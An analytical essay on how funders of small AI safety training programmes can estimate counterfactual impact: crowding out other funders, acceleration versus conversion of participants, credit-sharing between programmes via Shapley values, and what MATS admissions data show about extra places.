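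A funder can treat volunteer mentors the same way, by counting only the grant as a cost and subtracting the value of the research the mentors would otherwise have done. That deduction may be large, because a mentor's alternative may be excellent safety research, whereas GiveWell thinks government staff in Burkina Faso would otherwise do work about 5% as valuable.

### How likely, and how soon

A reader of GiveWell's blog asked why it put the chance in Sokoto at 20%. GiveWell replied that these numbers are necessarily subjective guesses. For Burkina Faso, it reasoned that the programme had been fully funded for years, which suggested that others would fill a gap, and that the Global Fund had once moved money there to fill one. But the Global Fund's malaria budget seemed to have stopped growing while needs rose. Staff thought there was a 50% chance that the true adjustment was a reduction of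 between 23% and 64%.

Funders can improve guesses like these by looking back at what happened when they didn't pay. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) followed up five cases in which the Against Malaria Foundation discussed paying for bed nets and then didn't. In Nigeria, a major funder stepped in within a couple of months. In Senegal and Sierra Leone, the nets arrived six to nine months late, and Sierra Leone's distribution took place during an Ebola outbreak. Togo waited at least 18 months, and areas with less malaria went without nets. Cameroon's distribution was about three years late and still hadn't happened when GiveWell wrote.

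Other funders eventually paid for all five, at least in part. These cases suggest that *p* is close to 100% if it means the chance that somebody would ever have paid, but 20% if it means the chance that somebody would have paid more or less on time. Five cases are too few to establish either figure, and GiveWell hadn't fully checked that a lack of money caused the delays. But the two figures differ so much that an estimate of *p* needs to specify the date by which somebody would have paid.

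The date matters even more for a small training programme, because its organisers may have taken other jobs by the time a late grant arrives. If another funder would have paid late, an on-time grant adds the value that the delay would have lost, plus the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. Suppose a late start would halve a course's value, and the other funder's next-best use of the money is half as good as the course run on time. The two halves add up to the full value of the course, so the grant does as much good as it would if no one else had been willing to fund the course.

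Grants can also change what others do in later years. GiveWell has seen national malaria programmes subtract expected Malaria Consortium funding when they apply to the Global Fund. It adds 20% to the estimated likelihood of replacement to allow for this, and calls the figure very uncertain. A training programme that expects a renewal may likewise stop applying elsewhere, and other funders may stop thinking of it as their responsibility. GiveWell takes off a further 5% because Malaria Consortium may shift its own money and fundraising to other work, as any operator that runs several programmes can.

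### What the other funder would do instead

GiveWell's adjustment is large because it thinks the displaced money does much less good. In AI safety, the other funder is often Coefficient Giving, and the money it saves should go to something near its funding bar. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* argues that this is normal for charities that depend on a few thoughtful donors, because those donors would otherwise have funded something nearly as good. If so, *u* is close to *a*, and a small funder needn't worry much about crowding out Coefficient. By the same reasoning, when the small funder is the only one willing to pay, it achieves less than it seems to, because its own money also had a good alternative use.

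But the money a funder saves when another funder pays may sit unspent. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually stay in an account for another year. An organisation in that position gains little from saving $50,000 and more from saving the hours the application would have taken. It saves those hours only if it hears about the other grant before it starts work on the application.

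*Calculating how much small donors funge with money* extends this by modelling a large funder that spends its capital at a steady rate but still has money left when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. If the funder planned to spend evenly over 20 years and AGI arrived after ten, it would have spent only half of each dollar that a small donor saved it. The post applies the model to Open Philanthropy's global health spending. The unspent share should be smaller for Coefficient's AI grants, since it is spending that money much faster.

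### Why good organisations still have funding gaps

A funder who finds an unfunded programme has to ask why the gap exists. That was the point of Scott Alexander's exchange with Muehlhauser in May 2026. Alexander couldn't see how Coefficient could be short of grantmakers while five groups he named, including MATS and the AI evaluation group METR, were short of money, when part-time evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund moved millions to such groups after a month or two of work. (Julia Wise pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind.)

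Muehlhauser gave four reasons, and each implies a different estimate for a second funder.

If the organisation is trying to diversify its funders, money from anyone other than Coefficient is scarce, and Coefficient won't replace it because the organisation doesn't want Coefficient to. A funder other than Coefficient therefore only needs to consider whether a third funder would pay.

Alternatively, the organisation could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's bar. Coefficient is again unlikely to pay, so *p* is low, but the funder with the most experience also thinks *a* is low. The grant makes sense if the second funder has a lower bar or a specific reason to disagree.

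The organisation may also have become able to use more money only after Coefficient's last review. In that case, Coefficient would probably provide the money eventually, and a second funder would mostly be getting it to the programme sooner. If the next review is eight months away, the value of the second funder's grant depends mostly on what the programme would lose by waiting until then.

Finally, the organisation may be waiting in Coefficient's queue. This looks much the same from outside, but the wait has no fixed end. A grant that covers one cohort during the wait is likely to achieve more per dollar than one that covers two years, since Coefficient would probably have paid for most of the second year.

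Muehlhauser also said that sometimes the gap has already been filled, because Coefficient has just approved a large grant and the news hasn't spread. He said he knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees that made him doubt them. An apparent gap can therefore mean that a programme needs money, that its new grant isn't widely known about yet, or that a funder has doubts about it, and emailing Coefficient may be the only way to find out which.

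### The claim that outside money does 2 to 5 times as much

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that Coefficient can typically point outside funders to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funder. If this held for small training programmes in general, a second funder could largely stop worrying that others would have paid anyway.

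The article gives four reasons. First, Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, such as some conservative policy groups. Second, many organisations need more varied funders, especially in policy, where a European group benefits from visibly European money. Third, other funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes. Coefficient admits that it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research, and that another fund was already active there. Fourth, the field as a whole has too little money, with climate philanthropy about 20 times as large.

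The last reason can't support the claim, because a general shortage raises the value of Good Ventures' dollars as much as anyone else's. The first reason is much better, because money for work that Good Ventures won't fund doesn't replace its money.

The second ground is also sound, but it is easy to overstate. Coefficient says that when a grantee limits how much it takes from one source, a dollar from another funder can unlock about a dollar from Good Ventures. That dollar has to come from somewhere, though. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar and the grantee does 1.5. The outside dollar puts two dollars into the grantee, worth 3 units, and takes one dollar away from the marginal grant, for a net gain of 2 units. To reach 5 units, the grantee would have to do 3 units per dollar, and if it is no better than the marginal grant, the match adds nothing. (If Good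 Ventures' dollar would otherwise have sat idle, the match is worth more.)

Coefficient also had an interest in making the claim. In the article, it invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, and says that it already advises more than 20 donors and is eager for more. It shows no calculation behind the range. Coefficient knows more than almost anyone about what goes unfunded, so the claim deserves some weight. But the claim is about opportunities that Coefficient has picked out for a donor, so it is little evidence about a course that a donor found alone.

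The claim is also a year old. In May 2026 Muehlhauser described dozens of philanthropists who hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, and some of that money will go to the same gaps. For an online research course that is eligible for Coefficient's open call and doesn't need a politically distinctive funder, a multiplier of 1 seems a better starting point. An operator can argue for a higher multiplier by showing that Coefficient has refused to fund the course, or that the course needs a second funder for some other reason.

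### First grants

Crowding out is hardest to estimate for a project's first grant. Few funders know the project exists, which makes *p* low, but the grant is often small enough that a determined founder could raise the money elsewhere or start without it.

The usual example is MATS, which grew from a $250,000 first grant to cohorts of around 100 fellows. If nobody else would have paid and the organisers would have given up, the first funder can claim to have made all of this growth possible. If another funder would have paid a year later, the grant only brought the programme forward by a year, which is still valuable but much less so. MATS's growth would look the same in both cases. Later funders also share the credit, since MATS couldn't have reached its current size on $250,000.

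In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates the donors' return as if they had been investors. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. This gives a 53-fold return, which would turn Manifund's $143,000 into $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget up to then.

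This calculation treats money raised as a measure of good done. Coefficient's $160 million would otherwise have gone to other grants, and GiveWell's method would subtract what those grants would have achieved. If Resolution is 20% better than those grants would have been, the net gain on Timaeus's share is worth $6.4 million and the return falls to about 11-fold. The calculation also assumes that Timaeus would have failed without its 2023 donors. Richardson makes a more modest claim for Manifund in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. He says that its regrantors were Timaeus's first funders, though not its largest, and that they sped up its work by months.

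Early funding may also have helped to attract later grants. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* says that early grants send a signal to other funders, and Timaeus later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The link is clearer in Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting*, which describes an $8,000 regrant that started a review of AI safety research. A post on the EA Forum mentioned it, and Coefficient then paid for the rest, although Coefficient could have spent that money on something else.

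### Why success stories can't measure this

Manifund writes that looking at some successes can prove the value of its programme, because giving depends on a few very successful grants. It chose most of the successes it lists by asking an AI model to rank all its past regrants in hindsight. This is a reasonable way to find good grants, and a few of them can make up for many failures if the returns are large enough. But it can't show how often projects depended on the early money, because the projects most likely to succeed are also the most likely to find another funder.

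Imagine 100 first grants, 20 of them to strong projects that go on to succeed and 80 to weak ones that don't. Other funders would have backed 15 of the strong projects and eight of the weak ones. That makes *p* 23% across all 100 grants but 75% among the successes, so only five of the 20 successes depended on the grant. The funder can truthfully publish all 20, but a reader who credits it with all of them will overestimate its impact fourfold, ignoring the value of the money that other funders saved.

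The best evidence is a record of what would have happened without the grant, made before anyone knows how the project turned out. Manifund's account of a $7,200 grant to Rob Long, who studies AI consciousness, at least gives a specific alternative: he would have spent the five weeks applying for jobs. Manifund calls the grant to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, less exciting than some of the others because Apollo had already received $2 million from larger funders. To measure how often early money is decisive, a funder would need notes like these on every grant it made, including the failures, and would have to check what became of similar projects it turned down.

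### The waiting game

A funder may decide to wait if it thinks another funder might pay. Suppose a course does 1.5 units of good per dollar, and each of two funders could do 1 unit per dollar with its own next-best grant but thinks the other's alternative spending is worth only 0.5 units per dollar. If *p* is the probability that the other funder would pay anyway, paying for the course is worth 1.5 − *p* units per dollar, which beats the next-best grant only if *p* is below 50%. If each funder believes the other will probably pay, both wait, and the course gets nothing even though both were willing to fund it.

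The problem depends on the funders disagreeing. If each thought the other's next-best grant was as good as its own, money saved by either would do equally well, so paying would beat waiting whenever *p* was below 100%. Funders with similar judgement should therefore worry less about who pays and more about paying on time.

Sharing intentions helps funders most with timing. GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* describes how, after the 2025 cuts to US aid, GiveWell risked both missing urgent gaps and filling gaps that another funder would have filled. Its contacts at other funders and charities were an important source of information for telling the two apart. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Larks suggested that Coefficient could tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of Muehlhauser's four reasons applied to each applicant.

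This would save a lot of guesswork, but it has two drawbacks. First, a funder who hears that Coefficient thinks a programme is below its bar may adopt that opinion, and independent opinions are one of the main benefits of having several funders. It seems safer to share dates and amounts freely, but opinions only when asked. Second, a funder who announces that it will pay if nobody else does also tells the others that they don't have to. Each funder then has a reason to sound less interested than it is.

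Funders can avoid some of this by making money available before they know what others will do. In April 2025, while US malaria funding was frozen, GiveWell recommended about $3.2 million so that preparations for malaria campaigns in six countries could go ahead. The money was largely in recoverable grants, which limited what GiveWell would lose if the US funding returned. According to GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps*, it returned in time everywhere except Cameroon.

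A regrantor could promise a course $40,000 if its pending application to another fund fails by 1 March. The operator could then book a venue and keep its staff. To avoid giving the other fund a reason to refuse, the regrantor could promise the $40,000 either way, to be spent on the next item in the operator's tiered budget if the other fund pays for the basic course. The other fund would then know that its grant would add training places.

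## Whether participants would have entered the field anyway

In 2022 the team behind BlueDot Impact ran an online course on AI alignment for 342 people, at a cost of £440 each. Two years later it looked them up online, sent them a survey, and concluded that 123 were working more or less full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course admitted them. It then checked the application forms of the 105 newcomers. Twenty had shown no interest in a safety career when they applied, and the team believes most of them would be doing something else without the course. The other 85 already wanted to enter the field, and the team credits the course with getting them there sooner and making them better at the work.

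Of the course's 105 newcomers to the field, 20 are conversions, or counterfactual entrants, and 85 are accelerations, people who would probably have joined later anyway. The course cost about £150,000, which is £1,400 per person if it gets full credit for all 105 and £7,500 if only for the 20 conversions.

The true split may differ from these figures. Plenty of people who intend to change career never do, so some of the 85 may be conversions. ChatGPT also came out between the two dates and drew many people's attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have found the field without any course. But the team could use plans that people had written down before the course began, whereas most programmes rely on what alumni remember afterwards.

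### What an earlier start is worth

A funder can put conversions and accelerations on one scale by asking what fraction of a conversion an earlier start is worth. Let *d* be the value of next year's work relative to this year's, *m* the number of years gained, and *H* the number of years between the earlier starting date and the point at which the person's work stops counting, because they leave the field or because it is too late to make a difference. If the person's output is steady, the fraction is

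$$\frac{1-d^{m}}{1-d^{H}}$$

The numerator is the value of the work the person does in the time gained, and the denominator is the value of everything they do from the earlier date on.

Some evaluators discount heavily, because they think safety work done soon has a better chance of mattering. In the comments on *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, by Holton and Yagudin (2024), Joel Becker pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, discounts by 20% a year in its own estimates. Holton noted that a three-year delay would then halve the value of a researcher's work. With *d* at 0.8, the fractions are:

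| Time gained | If work counts for 10 years | If work counts for 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 11% |
| 6 months | 12% | 22% |
| 1 year | 22% | 41% |
| 3 years | 55% | 100% |

Bringing someone into the field earlier is worth more when less time remains for their work to matter. If only the next three years matter, recruiting someone who would otherwise have joined in three years is worth as much as recruiting someone who would never have joined. The percentages should also be somewhat higher for people who improve with experience, since starting earlier makes them more experienced at every later date.

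If BlueDot's 85 accelerated participants each gained six months and their work counts for ten years, their combined gain is equivalent to ten conversions. The cost per conversion or equivalent then falls from £7,500 to £5,000. If they each gained a year, it falls to about £3,900. BlueDot's published analysis doesn't include an estimate of the months gained, so a funder would have to guess.

ARENA, which teaches technical skills in London, has tried to measure part of this. Its 29 participants in early 2026 estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.4 weeks on average, compared with four weeks of teaching. Saving 5.4 weeks is worth about 2.6% of a conversion on the ten-year assumption, or three-quarters of one conversion for the whole cohort. This estimate leaves out the contacts and confidence participants gained, and the chance that some would never have finished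 alone. However, ARENA sent out its decisions six weeks before the programme began, so anyone who put off studying until it started lost about as much time as they later saved.

### The AI Safety Camp assessment

The fullest public attempt to count conversions at a small programme is the AI Safety Camp assessment, which the consultancy Arb Research published in January 2024. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and one of them, Remmelt, said in a comment under it that they had paid $10,000 from separate funding. Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Sam Holton, who isn't described as an alumnus, investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft. Holton and Yagudin declare the commission and these connections at the start. They also name Leech as a typical example of the researchers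 the camp produces.

One of Arb's two data sources was a survey of participants from every camp, which received 24 replies, from about 10% of participants. Four of the 24, or 16.7%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. (Elsewhere the assessment mentions five.) Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already heading. People with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer a survey, so Arb also calculated the rate on the assumption that the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, and got four out of 249, or 1.6%.

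Arb also tracked 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online and long enough ago for careers to have changed. Twenty-one of them had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it, excluding their camp projects and follow-up work. Arb then filtered out those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, and judged that eight people, or 7.9% of those tracked, had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

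Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable of these figures and was 70% confident that 5–10% of future participants would become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. This surprised him, because he had expected to find almost no real changes of career. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 4% to 15%, but the bigger uncertainty is whether those eight people would have become researchers without the camp. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that it attracts people already interested in AI safety. On the other hand, a count based on publications misses anyone who went into engineering, policy or operations without publishing.

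The organisers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Arb assumed 100 participants and calculated the cost per new researcher:

| Annual budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The survey's extremes would give a much wider range, from $3,600 per new researcher (at 16.7% and the small budget) to about $187,000 (at 1.6% and the large budget).

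These figures are all averages. Arb assumed 100 participants at both budgets, so the extra $240,000 produces additional researchers only if it raises the conversion rate, and Arb didn't estimate whether it would. If it raised the rate from 5% to 10%, each additional researcher would cost $48,000. If it raised the rate by one percentage point, the one additional researcher would cost $240,000.

Linsefors estimates that stipends took 76% of the full budget but brought not much more than 20% of the value. If the full $300,000 produced 7.5 new researchers and stipends accounted for 20% of them, stipends would have produced 1.5 researchers at about $152,000 each, and the rest of the budget six at $12,000 each. The overall average of $40,000 per researcher would be a poor estimate of either cost.

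Arb's comparisons with other uses of money have a similar weakness. It noted that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people learning safety skills averaged $53,000 a year, and that supporting a working researcher cost the fund about $80,000 a year. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that it makes little sense to compare the cost of a new researcher with that of a year of an existing one's work if that work depends on producing new researchers first. Jan Kulveit objected to grouping together camps whose formats and leaders had differed so much. Leech answered that the main estimates used only the online camps, but agreed that they probably don't generalise. The camp also grew from 32 participants in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, and its conversion rate may have changed as it grew.

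The assessment gives no credit for acceleration, even though twice as many survey respondents reported a nudge as a conversion. The omission may matter less than that ratio suggests. If a third of 100 participants gained three months each, their combined gain would equal about two conversions on the ten-year assumption, compared with the five to ten conversions that Arb expected.

### What MATS alumni credit to the programme

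MATS, which has a far larger budget than AI Safety Camp, has published more detailed alumni surveys than any small fellowship. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all surveyed alumni working in the field would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply were in it, and 90% if all of them were.

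About 68% of respondents to MATS's survey had published alignment research during or since the programme, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

The 78% is hard to use because it combines people who said "possibly", who may mean a 10% chance, with people who said "probably", who may mean 90%. Asking for a probability would be better. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that 19 participants in a small part-time programme gave themselves an average chance of 41.8% of finishing the same curriculum alone. If they were right, the programme produced about 11 completions that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Finishing a curriculum falls well short of entering the field, but an operator could ask about jobs in the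 same way.

Funders should add up the probabilities that participants would not have changed their plans otherwise, instead of counting everyone above a threshold as one conversion. In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours counted a change of plan if someone had taken a different job or course and there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so otherwise. Of 1,021 people who said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 met that standard. Someone who only just met it represents 0.3 of a conversion in expectation.

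MATS asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would have done that winter instead. This is a good question because people find it easier to describe a particular alternative than to judge a programme's overall influence. But scholars could choose several answers, so it is difficult to tell how many would have done safety research anyway.

A further survey, in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies from alumni of cohorts up to summer 2025. MATS (2026) used it in a review of how the programme selects fellows. Alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS gives no response rate. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from a mentor and 13 individual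 support from staff. Skills were the most common answer, yet MATS concludes that connections and résumés dominate and that people named skills less often.

The same survey's employment figures need similar care. MATS counts 94% of the latest cohort's 18 respondents as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. Both figures can describe people's main jobs only if the categories overlap, so a funder would need to know how MATS defined them before quoting either.

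The distinction between skills and résumés matters to a funder because better skills make someone's research more valuable wherever they end up, while a better résumé may only help them beat another applicant to a job. A better résumé can also save the employer time and lead to a better match, however. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents said MATS had increased their skills in a way that helped with hiring, and 38% said it had given them credentials employers could recognise.

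Thirty per cent of the 2024 respondents would have taken part without a stipend. People this committed may have entered the field anyway, or they may have expected the programme to help them so much that it was worth attending unpaid. The figure is better evidence of the marginal value of stipends, since the money didn't affect whether those people came. MATS reduced its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter 2023–24 programme after feedback from alumni, and a small programme that could do the same might pay for more places without asking for a larger grant.

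Surveys can also reveal harm if operators ask about it. One MATS respondent said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme and were unsure whether that was good. Another said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety. MATS also identified three alumni who classed their work as AI capabilities, including two in pretraining at Anthropic. A programme that moves someone from safety research into making AI more powerful may do harm, although people disagree about how to judge such jobs.

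### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

In September 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety reviewed the published results of 17 talent programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group of any kind or fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave response rates for their surveys, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The reviewer estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

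AI Safety Camp was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd replied that he thought the camp had done so because its fundraising was largely unsuccessful, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. He also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS that it never published. The largest funder may therefore have evidence that isn't public. But a regrantor with $30,000 to give to a small course can't use unpublished analysis, and nobody outside Coefficient can check how it handled the counterfactual.

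Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim for all its alumni's jobs to be ones they wouldn't have got without it. He had said much the same in 2024, when he explained that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Linsefors accepted this description for MATS but not for AI Safety Camp, which takes people at many different stages, including some with full-time jobs.

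If acceleration is the goal, a programme can be judged by how soon its participants start working in the field. The reviewer pointed out that the time to a first role is observable and would be easier to analyse than a yes-or-no outcome. It still needs a comparison group, and the reviewer suggested applicants the programme had narrowly rejected. Kidd argued that the best applicants would go somewhere better if they could. Their choice of MATS is good evidence that they expected it to help them, but it doesn't show by how much, because someone who chooses MATS over a nearly equal alternative gains very little.

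One commenter thought a study of borderline applicants would miss most of the impact, because one person in a cohort of 60 might produce half of the cohort's impact. Another, who works with the training organisation ML4Good, said that its programme exists mainly for the best three participants in a group of 15. The reviewer answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without the programme, so it may contribute little to their impact, even though that impact is high.

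Borderline applicants may produce more conversions than the strongest ones. Suppose 90% of the strongest applicants enter the field with the programme and 80% without it, while the figures for borderline applicants are 35% and 20%. Places for the borderline group then produce 15 conversions per 100 instead of ten, even though far fewer of that group end up in the field. Funding additional places therefore doesn't always mean a lower *e*, even if the extra participants are weaker. However, if an exceptional researcher's work is worth ten times an average one's, helping that person start six months earlier is worth more than one ordinary conversion.

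The reviewer also pointed out that a new hire adds to the field only if the employer wouldn't otherwise have found someone equally good, which surveys of participants can't establish. If three equally able people apply for one job, training a fourth adds almost nothing unless somebody creates another job. The reviewer cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that research programmes would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and her view that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grantmakers. If she is right about the shortage, a small programme that brings one experienced manager into the field could be worth more than one that brings in several junior researchers.

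The reviewer suggested asking hiring managers, at the point of hire, who else was in the final group and what the managers would have done without the successful candidate. An operator who places five people a year could send five emails, and a funder would learn more from the answers than from another placement rate. After reading the review, ML4Good published an impact assessment that included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

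### When two programmes claim the same person

In a comment on the AI Safety Camp assessment, one alumnus said he had got his start in alignment through the camp. During his project he began spending time with EleutherAI, an open research group, and took an online safety course. He then went through two stages of MATS and received a grant to do independent research. The organisers of the camp, the course and MATS, as well as the funder, could all truthfully claim to have helped produce a researcher.

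For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships that can lead directly to jobs. He found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The share was 20.6% for MATS and 32.3% for Talos, a European policy programme. He also found 13 links between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. The real overlap is probably larger, since people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

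Clay thought it inefficient that 11.1% went on to another fellowship. A commenter replied that some people may simply need six months of training where others need three. Clay's quick estimate that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety doesn't show which programmes they needed. He also estimated that about 30 worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

Two programmes may also have contributed to the same organisation. A MATS alumnus reported that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, while AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff among the camp's alumni. If Apollo needed both programmes, each could count the whole organisation as part of its impact.

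Suppose 100 people take a part-time course and then a full-time fellowship. Ten would enter the field with neither, 20 with only the course, 30 with only the fellowship, and 70 with both. Together, the programmes add 60 entrants. Without the course there would be 40 fewer, and without the fellowship 50 fewer. If each programme reports its own counterfactual impact, their claims add up to 90 entrants, which is 30 more than the actual total of 60.

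Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a method from game theory that always makes the shares add up to the total. It imagines the programmes arriving in every possible order and averages what each one adds. If the course comes first, it raises the number of entrants from ten to 20. If it comes second, it raises the number from 30 to 70. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(20-10)+\tfrac{1}{2}(70-30)=25$$

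and the same calculation gives the fellowship 35.

Counterfactual impact and Shapley values differ most at the extremes. If a person needs both programmes to enter the field, each programme has a counterfactual impact of one entrant, for a total of two. If either programme would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the person needed one of them. Sempere compares this second case to calculus, which Newton and Leibniz would each have invented without the other. Shapley values give each programme half the credit in both cases.

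Sempere argues that funders who maximise their Shapley value per dollar will do more good overall than those who maximise their counterfactual impact. Whether this holds for a particular grant depends on what the funder is deciding. Suppose the course costs $1 million, the fellowship costs $1.4 million, and the funding bar is $30,000 per entrant.

| | Course | Fellowship | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
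| Cost per entrant, counterfactual | $25,000 | $28,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost per entrant, Shapley | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If the fellowship is already funded and will run regardless, the course is a good grant at $25,000 per entrant. A funder who used the Shapley figure would reject it and lose 40 entrants, even though they would have cost less than the most the funder is willing to pay per entrant. But if one funder is deciding whether to fund both programmes, or two funders are each relying on the other, the counterfactual figures make both grants look good even though together they cost $40,000 per entrant and should be rejected.

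Usually the other programme's future is uncertain. Suppose the fellowship has a 60% chance of running next year, and the course would produce 40 entrants if it runs and ten if it doesn't. The expected number is then 28, and at about $36,000 each, the course is now too expensive. A funder of introductory courses therefore needs to know whether there will be places for their graduates. This is easy to check, but applications rarely include it.

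A funder can't make any of these calculations from alumni numbers alone. In the example, the funder can observe the 70 people who entered the field but has to estimate the 10, 20 and 30. Kidd proposes judging each programme by how well and how cheaply it moves people through its own stage, and sending money to whichever stage is delaying the rest. This avoids dividing credit between stages, is quicker, and directly addresses where another dollar would help. Linsefors rejects the pipeline model because people don't move through the stages in order. For example, one of the camp's research leads came back the next year as an ordinary participant to lend expertise to someone else's project.

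For a small programme, it may be enough to ask each alumnus which other programmes they attended and how likely they would have been to enter the field without this one, without the others, and without any of them. The answers will be rough, but they cover the last two cases, which an ordinary alumni survey leaves out.

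## What happens to applicants a programme turns away

Funders can look at what rejected applicants did without the programme, whereas alumni can only guess what they would have done. Rejected applicants also help funders estimate the effect of adding places, because those near the top of the rejected list would fill them. These near-miss applicants are the most useful for both estimates, since they resemble the last people admitted.

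### How good the next person would be

How much weaker the next applicants are depends on how far scores fall as the programme goes down its list, and on how well those scores measure ability. Let *r* be the correlation between applicants' scores and how well they would actually do. If both follow a normal distribution and are in standard deviations, the expected gap in ability between the people admitted and the next in line is

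$$r\,(\bar{s}_{\text{admitted}} - \bar{s}_{\text{next}})$$

where each *s* is a group's average score. Take a fellowship with 38 places that accepts 3.5% of its applicants. If it adds ten places, the ten newcomers score about 0.45 standard deviations below the average of the first 38. If *r* is 0.5, they would do about 0.23 standard deviations worse. If the scores are pure noise, the newcomers would do just as well as the others. Poor selection therefore makes extra places more valuable relative to existing ones, because it leaves more good people on the rejected list.

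The most detailed public data on this come from MATS, which is much larger than the programmes discussed here. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for cohort 10.0, which ran in summer 2026. An AI model graded the applications. About 600 people advanced on their scores and others by different routes, bringing the number who reached the mentors to 804. The mentors worked in "streams", each with its own research area, and ranked the applicants they wanted. In total, 189 people were ranked by at least one stream, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

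These figures come from a set of 31 analyses dated May 2026 that names no author or publisher. The analyses use application records and mentor ratings that only MATS would hold, and include recommendations for the design of its next admissions round, so they almost certainly come from MATS or somebody working for it. MATS's *Summer 2026*, an official programme page, confirms the size of the cohort but not the selection data. The technical notes mention an instruction file for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests that an AI model did much of the work. The counts deserve more trust than the commentary, because some of the conclusions contradict the tables beside them.

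MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at people who reached mentors despite scoring below the cut-off. In the largest track, empirical research, 118 applicants advanced this way because the AI model had recommended them for particular streams. Mentors ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of all 791 empirical applicants at that stage, or 20% excluding the 118. Mentors seriously considered 45% of the 118, for example by giving them a work test or an interview, which is close to the 50% for the whole group. The 118 were probably better than a random sample from below the cut-off, since the model had selected them. Even so, lowering the cut-off a little would have let through some people whom mentors wanted.

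The fairest comparison would be with people who only just passed. For this, the analysis uses the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced normally, and no mentor ranked any of them. But their average score was 0.06 out of 4, while people rejected at that stage averaged 1.78. They can't have narrowly passed on their scores, so something is wrong with the data or the definition of the group.

MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives a clearer picture. It divides all 1,683 empirical applicants into fifths by score, and its percentages imply these numbers:

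| Score | Reached mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Top fifth | 337 | 97 | 29% |

Nearly everyone in the top fifth advanced, compared with 58% of the next fifth, so the main cut-off probably fell within that second group. Mentors ranked people from the second group half as often as people from the top fifth, and the share ranked falls gradually below that. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a strict minimum score, on the grounds that low scorers who advance "essentially never get ranked". But its own table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 2% of the fourth-lowest tenth, which does not support a strict minimum.

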